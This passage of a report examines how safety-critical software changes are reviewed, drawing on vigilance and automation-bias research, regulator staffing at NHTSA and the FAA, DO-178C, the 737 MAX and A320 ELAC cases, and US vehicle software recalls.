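Research on attention began with safety-critical work. During the Second World War, Britain's air force found that radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. Mackworth (1948) reproduced the problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move in regular steps around a blank dial and reported when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did not recover after that.

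Safety drivers in test vehicles have a similar job. In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB concluded that the safety driver was distracted by a mobile phone and failed to watch the road. It also criticised Uber for not supervising its drivers closely enough, given how easily people become complacent when a machine usually works.

People also miss more faults when faults are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner.

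This matters for triage, where most flags may be false alarms. If 10 of the 1,000 flags in the illustrative release were real faults and reviewers missed 30% of them, 3 faults would get through in each release and 78 in a year. An engineer with half an hour for each flag should do better than a volunteer glancing at a picture for a few seconds, but no study has measured the miss rate in triage for automated driving. A company could measure its own miss rate by planting known faults among the flags.

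### Approving what the machine proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students for it in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, 65% of the students followed it, although the instruments contradicted it and the researchers had told them the instruments were always right.

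Professionals show the same weakness as students. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced rated only 46% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right.

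The medical study is closer to safety review, because trained people were judging images in their own field, though neither experiment involved driving software. Both suggest a problem with a common way of saving time, in which a program labels each flag as a probable fault or a probable false alarm and an engineer confirms the label. The engineer will work faster but may catch few of the program's mistakes.

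Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 30% of the faults, together they miss 9%. But if both see the same wrong label first, they may miss many of the same faults.

### Review queues as AI writes more code

AI coding tools create more work for reviewers. In ordinary software, a programmer submits a proposed change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the main program. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of a large multinational company, starts from the observation that AI has increased the number of pull requests beyond what human reviewers can handle.

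Reviewers in other organisations describe a similar strain. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), they reported more pressure from the number of reviews. About 61% considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 26% called them a major one. These are reviewers' impressions, as the survey did not time their work.

Some projects seem to have responded by reviewing less. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) compares changes made by people and by AI agents in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agents' changes were less likely to be reviewed, though the gap has been narrowing. The projects that use agents most may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison does not show that AI caused the difference.

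Triage can reduce the load on reviewers. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 changes written by AI agents. Developers merged 28.3% of them instantly, while others led to long exchanges that the agents often abandoned. The paper's model uses simple clues, such as the size of the change and the types of file, to predict which changes will take the most effort to review. Reviewers who looked only at the 20% it ranked highest would see 69% of the high-effort changes, about three and a half times as many as in a random 20%.

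This result is less reassuring for safety work because the model predicts which changes will take up a reviewer's time. A dangerous change can be short and easy to read, or can cause trouble elsewhere in the software, as in Waymo's school-bus recall. Even at predicting effort, the method would miss 31% of the difficult cases.

These four studies all concern ordinary software, and the nearest evidence from the car industry is much more limited. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 industry specialists and researchers about AI safety for *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), a master's thesis written with IBM, and then asked six of them to assess the resulting guidelines. The interviewees said that the burden of verification leads to shortcuts and that the many variants of each vehicle require extra testing. They wanted more automation but distrusted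 current AI, and insisted on keeping a person in the process because a person can be held accountable. The thesis reports these specialists' views of the difficulties, but gives no figures for hours spent or reviews left unfinished.

### The US road safety agency

In the United States, NHTSA looks for defects in vehicles already on the road and does not approve each software release before it goes into service. Its staff's workload therefore depends on how many incidents and complaints come in. The agency has been losing staff while robotaxi fleets have grown.

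The table shows its staff in full-time equivalents by fiscal year, which starts in October. The figures up to 2024 come from the US Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation FY2027 Funding Request* (2026), and the later ones come from NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*.

| Fiscal year | Whole agency | Vehicle safety account |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 646 | – |
| 2023 | 751 | – |
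| 2024 | 848 | – |
| 2025 | 782 | 484 |
| 2026 | 590 | 390 |
| 2027 (requested) | 544 | 368 |

CRS puts the total for 2025 at 762, but by either count the agency lost almost a quarter of its staff in the following year. In February 2025, after the first cuts, an NHTSA spokesman told Fortune (2025) that the agency had kept its critical positions and was still considerably larger than four years earlier. The agency is no longer larger than it was four years ago, as it now has fewer people than in 2022.

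The vehicle safety account fell by 19% between 2025 and 2026. It pays for defect investigations, research, rulemaking and fuel economy standards, and NHTSA gives no separate figure for the investigators. The further reduction requested for 2027 would come mostly from moving 30 support posts to a central office of the Department of Transportation.

The loss of a few specialists may matter more than the total. Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency* describes a team of about seven people working on the safety of automated vehicles, three of whom lost their jobs in early 2025. One of the dismissed engineers said that very few people in the federal government had been able to properly understand a safety case for such vehicles, and that now almost nobody could. A dismissed employee has reason to stress the damage, but losing almost half the team is a large loss.

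NHTSA was slow even when it was growing. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, examined the agency's defects office and made 12 recommendations. NHTSA aimed to finish a preliminary investigation within 120 days and a full engineering analysis within a year. The auditors sampled 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had missed their deadlines, Motor1 reports.

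Recent cases have run well past the first of these targets. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the agency took about a year and a half to move to an engineering analysis, by which time it was looking at nine crashes. At one release every three weeks, Tesla could have replaced the software 26 times in that period. NHTSA's first investigation of how Waymo vehicles behave around school buses stayed open for 385 days before the recall query replaced it.

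Investigations can run long because companies take time to answer questions or new incidents widen a case, so their length doesn't prove that there are too few investigators. An up-to-date audit could separate these causes from understaffing, but DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists no audits of NHTSA between October 2025 and March 2026, compared with four of the FAA. The 2023 findings predate the cuts, so they can't be used to measure the cuts' effect.

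### The aviation regulator

Claims Journal's *US Auto Safety Agency Shedding More Than 25% Of Employees* (2025) reports that the Transportation Department shed more than 4,000 employees in 2025, over 2,100 of them from the FAA, and that Secretary Sean Duffy said it had not cut any safety-critical staff. Even so, people left safety-critical jobs faster than the FAA could replace them. In fiscal 2025 it hired 338 safety inspectors, who oversee airlines, factories and repair stations, and lost 424.

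The FAA plans to hire 351 inspectors in fiscal 2026 and assumes it will lose an average of 292 a year over the next decade. If losses stayed at the 2025 level, the number of inspectors would keep falling despite the extra hiring.

The FAA's safety engineers, who assess aircraft designs, are closer to the people who would review driving software. The agency hired 60 of them in fiscal 2025 and plans to hire 90 in 2026. Over ten years, it expects to hire 75 and lose 66 each year, a net gain of nine a year. It also expects new work in that period from commercial drones, electric aircraft and software that learns. The FAA delegates much of its checking to people employed by the manufacturers, so its headcount understates the number of reviewers.

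In *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, Behm (2026) told Congress that a recent audit found 33% of inspector posts vacant in the FAA office that oversees United Airlines. The International Federation of Airworthiness adds that two inspectors covered an operation that handles more than 2,000 engines, and that one of them was due to retire in 2026. In the queue model, when one of two equally busy inspectors retires, the other's load doubles. If each was busy more than half the time before the retirement, the remaining inspector could never catch up.

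The FAA sometimes coped with a shortage of inspectors by using video links for inspections that would normally have to be done in person. Yamat (2026) reports that the auditors considered this improper in some cases. Behm points out that the FAA feeds inspection results into models that help it decide where to inspect next, and that these models do not account for the greater uncertainty of virtual inspections. A shortage of inspectors can therefore reduce the number of inspections and also worsen the FAA's choice of what to inspect.

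This audit concerned aircraft maintenance, not software review, but it is direct evidence from safety-critical work that an overstretched regulator may replace a thorough check with a weaker one before it openly stops checking.

Backlogs can also shrink. Pilots with certain medical conditions need special permission to fly. The FAA cut its backlog of applications for this permission from more than 12,300 to under 5,000 during fiscal 2025, and the average time to decide fell from 166 days to 105. Medical applications resemble each other far more than software changes do, so their review is easier to speed up.

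### Who could do more of the checking

Hiring more reviewers takes time because the work calls for experience. New employees in the FAA's safety organisation are 46 years old on average, and the average age of its whole staff is 54. The agency offers some inspectors $25,000 to take posts in places where it struggles to recruit. It competes for experienced staff with the companies it oversees, so hiring an engineer often leaves a manufacturer with one fewer.

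Independent assessors are even harder to find, because they need independence as well as knowledge of the system. For the most safety-critical functions, ISO 26262 requires the person who assesses functional safety to be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over the release. A company short of assessors therefore cannot use the engineers who built the system, although they know it best. Someone outside the department has to learn the system and keep learning as it changes.

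There is no public count of the safety engineers or independent assessors qualified to review automated driving, and no figure for how many the industry needs. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, previously found that the Department of Transportation had not fully assessed whether its own staff had the skills to oversee automated technologies. In June 2026, GAO reported in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) that the department had still not consistently assessed skills and staffing gaps in its most critical posts, and repeated that the department needs a comprehensive plan for automated vehicles.

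### People, computers, tools or requirements

*Level Up!* describes a disagreement among engineers of ordinary software about human review. Some see it as the bottleneck that keeps companies from getting the full benefit of AI, while others want people to remain accountable and involved at every step. Both could be right, since a slow check can still be worth the delay. They disagree mainly about how many faults the check prevents, and studies of automation bias suggest that this depends on how the reviewer works. A reviewer who only confirms a machine's result adds delay and perhaps little protection.

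Computing also costs money. Four million tests of the length in the CRISP study take about 433,000 hours of computing. At the example's flag rate, engineers would also spend 2,000 hours on triage, in addition to the 2,600 hours for fixed review and affected items. If computing cost $1 an hour and engineers cost $100 an hour, which are also invented figures, each release would cost $433,000 for computing and $460,000 for engineers. Computing might well take up about half of the budget, although a company can add computers more easily than experienced engineers.

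Poor tools make a team seem short of people, because engineers spend hours on work that software could do, such as revising safety documents by hand. Nouri proposes ways to speed up this work with less involvement from engineers. In the formula, better tools reduce the hours per item and per flag. They save less time on fixed review, where senior staff have to weigh conflicting evidence and take responsibility for the decision.

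Vague requirements add hours to every part of checking. If nobody has defined how long a car may block an ambulance, reviewers have to discuss each flagged case, and two of them may reach opposite conclusions about the same event. More staff would not solve this and might produce more disagreement. NHTSA is only now starting to fill this gap in the United States. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency wants to define the behaviour it expects of automated vehicles, with tests to measure it. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to be able to tell with certainty whether a vehicle complies. The agency hopes to finish the rules before the current presidential term ends in January 2029.

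The evidence of a staff shortage is strongest for regulators, where official figures show vacancies, departures and missed deadlines. The evidence for companies is indirect. Their safety work relies on expert judgement, experts take a long time to hire, and human attention has measurable limits. But outsiders cannot tell how much time a release spends waiting for a reviewer rather than for a simulation, a missing document or a decision about how the car should behave. A developer could find out by recording the cause of each delay, though none has published such a record.

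## How aviation reviews software changes, and two failures

Aviation has had guidance on airborne software since 1982. The guidance settles much of what developers of automated driving still decide for themselves, including how thoroughly to check a change, who must check it independently and what the regulator may ask to see. Aviation's review of software has also failed in ways that matter for cars, most seriously with the Boeing 737 MAX and more recently with a software release for the Airbus A320.

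### How much checking each level requires

The current guidance is DO-178C, which the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable way to show that software meets the safety rules, though the guidance is not law. Safety engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. That effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

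| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Structural coverage in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the same totals. The totals also agree with the breakdown in *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA. The step from Level C to Level B adds seven objectives: three on whether the software suits the computer it will run on, three on whether its requirements, design and code can be verified, and one on test coverage. The step from Level D to Level C is much larger because engineers must also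 check the detailed design and the source code.

An independent check is done by someone who did not write the item being checked. Published counts of these checks differ by three at every level. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, while the other count is 30, 18, 5 and 2. Holloway and Graydon list 13 independent checks that Level B adds to Level C, which fits both counts. The extra three may be the objectives on dealing with the certification authority, which apply at all four levels but do not require an independent checker.

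Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Suppose a program pushes the nose down when three conditions hold: the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. Engineers might run these tests:

| Test | Angle of attack high | Flaps up | Autopilot off | Nose-down command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
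| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Test 1 runs the statement that lowers the nose, which is enough for Level C. Tests 1 and 2 together make the decision both true and false, as Level B requires. Level A needs all four tests, because engineers must show that each condition can change the result by itself. For ten such conditions, 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations would be enough.

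Developers must also keep traceability records that link requirements to code and code back to requirements, which makes it easy to spot code that serves no requirement and requirements that nobody has tested.

These checks compare the software with its requirements. In test 1, the program lowers the nose whether the angle really is high or a broken sensor gives a false high reading, and it passes either way. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to supply good requirements and assign the right level. They warn that a developer can follow the guidance and still correctly implement bad requirements. They published this in January 2018, nine months before the first crash of a 737 MAX.

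They also found that DO-178C and its supporting papers often give no reason why meeting a particular group of objectives should be enough. Assessors differ in how much proof they require that the records are complete and correct, which may explain why companies report doing such different amounts of work to get approval.

### What happens to a change

In the United States, a change to an aircraft's design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major. This classification determines when and how closely the FAA gets involved, according to a draft circular from the agency (FAA, 2009). A company can usually get a minor change approved through a method agreed with the FAA in advance, without first submitting the evidence. If a dangerous change is wrongly classified as minor, the people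 best placed to question it may therefore not review it.

The FAA's process for changing approved software is much like the one car developers use. Engineers review the software's service history, including earlier safety orders and unresolved problem reports, and check that its software level is still high enough for the new use. They then carry out a change impact analysis, repeat the verification that the analysis shows is needed, and summarise the results in a document for the authority. The FAA also recommends as best practice that the analysis name the released version being changed and list the problems the change is meant to correct.

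The FAA also has requirements for loading new software onto the aircraft. Developers have to protect the software against corruption and partial loading, give maintenance staff a way to verify the part number afterwards, and prevent anyone from accidentally starting an update in flight.

Waymo's engineers do comparable work, and its reviewers may be just as demanding. But an aircraft maker must show the FAA any of the evidence it requests before the software enters service, while no US federal agency approves a robotaxi's software in advance.

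Manufacturers rarely publish the cost of reviewing a change, so most of the public evidence is about how long reviews take. Boeing's correction of the 737 MAX took 20 months, from the US grounding in March 2019 to the FAA's approval in November 2020, although that review also covered pilot training and other parts of the aircraft. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that a much smaller fault in the same aircraft's navigation software first appeared at the Canadian airline WestJet in November 2024, and that the FAA completed its safety review of the fault only in October 2026.

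Going back to an earlier release can be far quicker. When regulators ordered airlines to remove the A320 release, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated the labour at three hours and $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for about 550 aircraft on the US register. The estimate excludes replacement computers, cancelled flights and engineering review, though little review was needed because the older release already had approval.

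### Qualifying a tool instead of checking its output

Engineers can let software do some of the checking, but only after they have checked that software, which the companion guidance, DO-330, covers. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that a tool needs qualification when it automates, reduces or replaces a step and nobody verifies its output. Evidence about the tool then substitutes for a person's check of every result.

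How much evidence a tool needs depends on the harm it could do. A program that turns a design into code for Level A software could insert an error into a flight-control computer, so it falls under the strictest of five qualification levels. A program that only compares test results with expected values could miss an error but cannot insert one, so it may need only the lowest level.

This would save little time for a developer that changes its tools often. AdaCore, which sells such tools, says that a qualification is valid only for a specific project and that a maker can at most call its product "qualifiable". The FAA expects companies to consider qualification again whenever they modify a tool. If a robotaxi company used a trained model to sort failed simulations and accepted its labels unchecked, it would have to consider qualification again each time it retrained the model, as well as reviewing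 the driving software itself.

### Why the FAA lets manufacturers check themselves

US law allows the FAA to authorise private individuals and companies to make safety findings on its behalf. Under the current system, called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to review designs for the FAA. The company pays them, but in this role they are supposed to represent the regulator.

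The FAA delegates work to manufacturers partly because their engineers know the designs best and partly because the agency could not do all the work itself. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that bringing the work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500.

Such a unit can examine far more than the regulator could, but its members depend on the company for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House transportation committee later obtained, 39% of the members who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Delegation also gives the manufacturer much influence over what information reaches the regulator. Both problems affected the review of the 737 MAX.

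### The 737 MAX as a failure of change review

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines and mounted them further forward than on earlier 737s. At high angles of attack, this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS acted in conditions like those in the test example, with a high angle of attack, the flaps up and the autopilot off.

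Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. In early 2016, test flights showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight that March, about a year before the FAA certified the aircraft.

| | Original MCAS | MCAS after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Where it could act | High speed | High and low speed, including soon after take-off |
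| What triggered it | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack |
| Largest stabiliser movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Each part of the change had an engineering reason. An aircraft close to a stall at low speed does not experience high g-forces, so MCAS could not require them before activating. The stabiliser also has less effect at low speed, so it has to move further. But the g-force condition had served as a cross-check on the angle-of-attack sensor, and MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. After the change, one faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down strongly near the ground, and do so again each time the pilots corrected it.

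This happened to a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In both cases MCAS responded to a false sensor reading as Boeing had designed it to, so more testing of the code against its requirements would not have revealed the danger.

Official reviews found that hardly anyone outside Boeing had seen the whole change. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the revision. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but its key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had concluded in October 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete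 function. The information was scattered across many documents, and different groups had received different parts of it.

Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it within about four seconds. The House committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Some members of the delegated unit knew of this but did not tell the FAA. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the faulty sensor that caused it. In the real failure, pilots also faced a shaking control column and several warnings that seemed unrelated to the stabiliser.

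Some of the missing information was withheld. In a January 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the wider use of MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one of them who stood trial. But even an honest company could have sent each part of the change to a different specialist without having anyone assess the parts together. Waymo's school-bus fault arose similarly, because a new prediction method and an older feature caused violations only in combination.

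The corrected MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

Congress changed the review process in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate the flight controls without a command from the pilots, and report later design changes that would materially alter what they have submitted. The FAA must examine the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on critical new features. It also approves the individual members of a manufacturer's unit, and the Act prohibits managers from interfering with them.

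These reforms directly address the missing information, but they cannot make delegated reviewers fully independent. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against unit members, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

### The A320 release that airlines had to remove

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the investigators' records, the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries. The crew landed in Tampa. In a fault report reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* (2025), JetBlue identified one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers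 (ELACs) as the cause. ELACs turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces.

The aircraft had the newest ELAC software, a release called L104. In an alert of 28 November, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus told airlines that one model of the computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran this release. Earlier releases on the same hardware and all releases on a newer model were unaffected. In the worst case, the elevator could move violently enough to overload the aircraft's structure. European and US regulators made the alert mandatory the same day, requiring airlines to return each affected aircraft to the previous release, L103+, before its next passenger flight.

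L104 was itself a safety upgrade. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) describes it as a way to make loss of control less likely. For example, L104 limits how far pilots can raise the nose after certain failures and keeps other protections working when some computers fail. Airlines gave up these functions when they went back to L103+ to remove the new vulnerability.

#### What investigators know about the cause

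In August 2026 the NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account calls the design of the ELAC software only a possible contributing factor. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, an early notice from the French investigators, BEA, places the drop during a likely switchover between ELACs and does not mention radiation. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that lawyers for three passengers use this difference to question Airbus's explanation. BEA's notice and Airbus's explanation can both be right, since corrupted data in one computer could have led the aircraft to switch to the other.

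The evidence therefore establishes that the nose dropped and that Airbus and the regulators considered L104 unsafe on this hardware, but not whether radiation struck the computer on that flight or which part of L104 made it vulnerable.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, offers a conjecture about the second point. Daniels, who co-wrote DO-178C, explains that a high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory or processor, turning a 0 into a 1. Designers cannot prevent every flip, so they make the system tolerate them. Three channels can do the same calculation, so that two can outvote a third that is wrong. Software can also keep several copies of important data. For the A380's landing gear, Daniels and colleagues stored critical values three times, once with every bit reversed, so that the program could spot a damaged copy and restore it from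 another.

Daniels suspects that L104 introduced functions that the other channels did not cross-check and that the software did not protect its data well enough. This would explain how a software change could make unchanged hardware more vulnerable. In a discussion among safety engineers, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, one participant suggests that a decision in new code could be more sensitive to a flipped bit than any in earlier versions. Neither had access to the design, and Daniels says that outsiders can only guess.

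If the conjecture is right, ordinary tests could easily have missed the fault. Even if tests had covered every condition in the code, the new functions would have worked correctly unless someone deliberately corrupted the data. Guidance on flipped bits already existed, so reviewers would have needed to ask whether the old functions' protection extended to the new ones.

Airbus was already offering L104 in February 2024, at least 20 months before the JetBlue flight, though Daniels finds it surprising that an upset occurred so soon after the release. Airlines installed it gradually, and a fault that depends on a particle striking a particular place at a particular moment may take many flying hours to appear. Robotaxi companies have the same difficulty with rare crashes. This supports checking the design for such weaknesses before release.

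Responsibility for the computer was also divided. Thales, the French company that makes the ELAC, said that its hardware met Airbus's specifications and that the software in question was not its responsibility, according to Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*. Airbus described a weakness in the combination of one computer with one software release, so an assessor who examined the hardware and software separately could have found both acceptable.

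#### How the reversal went

Airbus issued its alert 29 days after the incident, whereas Waymo took 38 days from its first known school-bus event to decide to deploy a fix. ch-aviation (2025) reports that airlines completed most of the Airbus changes overnight on 28 and 29 November. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed work soon afterwards.

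Fewer aircraft needed a change than the figure of 6,000 suggests, at least in some fleets, and airlines had to find out which ones. American Airlines first counted about 340 and then, after Airbus clarified the criteria, 209. Turkish Airlines needed to change only eight of its 177 aircraft in the family. Whether an aircraft needed the change depended on its ELAC model, its software and other equipment, such as the type of wingtip. A robotaxi company that controls its whole fleet should be able to identify the affected vehicles much faster.

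The reversal was possible because L103+ was still available, approved and compatible with the aircraft. It also required revising the flight manuals to match the older software. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, keeps the ban on L104 but allows airlines to install later versions that Airbus has cleared. The directive does not name a version that restores the lost protections.

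### Approving software that has learned its behaviour

Both failures involved conventional code, which engineers can trace to written requirements. A neural network fits DO-178C much less well. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), researchers tried to meet the Level C objectives with a network that recognises the signs beside runways. They treated the trained model as the detailed design and had colleagues review it against the requirements. They found no relevant measure of test coverage, and they left out statement coverage because it would not be representative.

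A network typically runs the same arithmetic on every image, so one picture of one sign could execute every statement in the program and give the developer full coverage. But the network's behaviour depends on its numerical weights, and executing the code provides almost no evidence that the weights are right.

EASA has gone furthest in proposing a replacement for these measures. Its March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not yet more autonomous ones. Developers would define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, keep the test data separate from the training data, and estimate how well the model will perform on unseen inputs. They would then verify that the model behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as it did in development. In November 2025, EASA began to turn this approach into formal rules with a proposal on trustworthy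 AI, which was open for comment until February 2026.

The FAA's July 2024 roadmap distinguishes a model that stops learning before release from one that keeps learning in service. The first kind can go through a review before each release, much like other software, while the second would need continual checks. The FAA wants to begin with uses where failure would do little harm and learn from them before it accepts riskier ones.

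Neither plan gives a developer a quick way to approve a retrained driving model. Robotaxi companies freeze their models before release, so they would avoid the hardest case, but somebody would still have to establish how well each retrained model performs. Approving a network that helps pilots read signs would also do little to justify approving one that drives a car by itself.

### What aviation has that robotaxis lack

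Aviation's method depends on slow change. According to Ostrower, the 737's flight management software has had four major updates since 1997, or about one every seven years. Tesla released at least seven versions of its driving software in 19 weeks. A company that released 26 versions a year and had to show that each one met all 71 Level A objectives would need 1,846 demonstrations a year, 780 of them with an independent checker. Aircraft makers avoid most of this repetition through impact analysis, which works poorly for a retrained network.

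Airlines can also decline an update. Ostrower reports that US airlines avoided the latest 737 MAX navigation software for years because of its glitches and kept using a version introduced almost a decade ago. Airlines act as a further check on the manufacturer because they have their own pilots and engineers and their own reasons to be cautious. A robotaxi company such as Waymo is both the developer and the operator.

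Flight-control software also has narrower functions than robotaxi software. An ELAC receives a limited set of measurements and commands, and engineers can specify in advance how the aircraft should respond to them. A robotaxi has to recognise a school bus, a police officer's gesture or a flooded road from camera and lidar data. Nobody can write a complete requirement for what each of these looks like, so checking the software against its requirements covers less of what the robotaxi has to do.

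Aviation also has trained crews, and regulators explicitly rely on them. In September 2026, CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reported that the navigation fault could switch off automatic guidance during an aborted landing. The FAA decided this was not a safety risk because the pilots keep full control and receive clear indications. A robotaxi company cannot make that argument because its cars have no driver on board. A remote worker can answer a question, as in the Austin school-bus case, but does not sit at the controls with months of training for the failure. The MAX is also a warning against relying too heavily on trained crews.

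Robotaxis have a large advantage over airliners because they can often pull over within seconds of detecting a fault, while an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Developers can therefore have a runtime monitor stop the car, and apply aviation's slow, strict methods to that monitor instead of to the whole driving system. But the software still has to detect that something is wrong and choose a safe place to stop. MCAS did not detect that its sensor reading was false, and some of the Waymo cars that drove past school buses had first stopped safely.

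## Rules for vehicle updates: recall, process audit and prior filing

An aircraft maker may have to show a regulator its evidence before new software is used in flight. For carmakers, the rules depend on where they sell. In the United States, they certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in when it suspects a defect. Under the United Nations rules that the European Union and Japan apply, an authority approves each type of vehicle and audits how its maker manages updates. China also approves vehicles before sale, and requires makers to file each over-the-air update with the government before sending it.

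| | United States | UN rules | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an official check | A suspected safety defect | An application for approval, an audit that falls due, or an update that affects an approval | Every over-the-air update |
| Who checks | NHTSA's defect investigators | A national approval authority, or a testing organisation it appoints | The industry ministry, with the market regulator for defects |
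| What they read | Crash reports, complaints and the maker's answers to questions | The maker's procedures and records, test reports and, for automated driving, the safety case | The maker's filing and, for larger changes, test evidence |
| What adds to the official workload | More defects and incidents | More makers, and more updates that affect approvals | More updates of any kind |

### Software recalls in the United States

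A recall can be carried out by software update, without a workshop visit. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify NHTSA and the owners and offer a free remedy. These duties follow from the defect, so they apply whether the remedy is a new brake hose or a download, even after the download is complete. For example, all of Waymo's affected cars had been running the school-bus fix for at least 23 days when the company filed its recall report.

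The filing still has practical effects. It puts on public record what went wrong, which vehicles had the fault and when the maker learned of it. Dealers may not sell a new car with an open recall until the defect is fixed. If the remedy seems inadequate, NHTSA can open a recall query, and it can seek penalties from a maker that reported a known defect late. Private owners also get a letter, though this means little for a robotaxi company that owns its fleet.

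NHTSA has had to insist on these filings. In August 2021, it began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, had hit stationary emergency vehicles. The next month, Tesla sent out an update that helped its cars detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but filed no recall. In October, NHTSA wrote to Tesla to ask why, and stated that a maker has to file if an over-the-air update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

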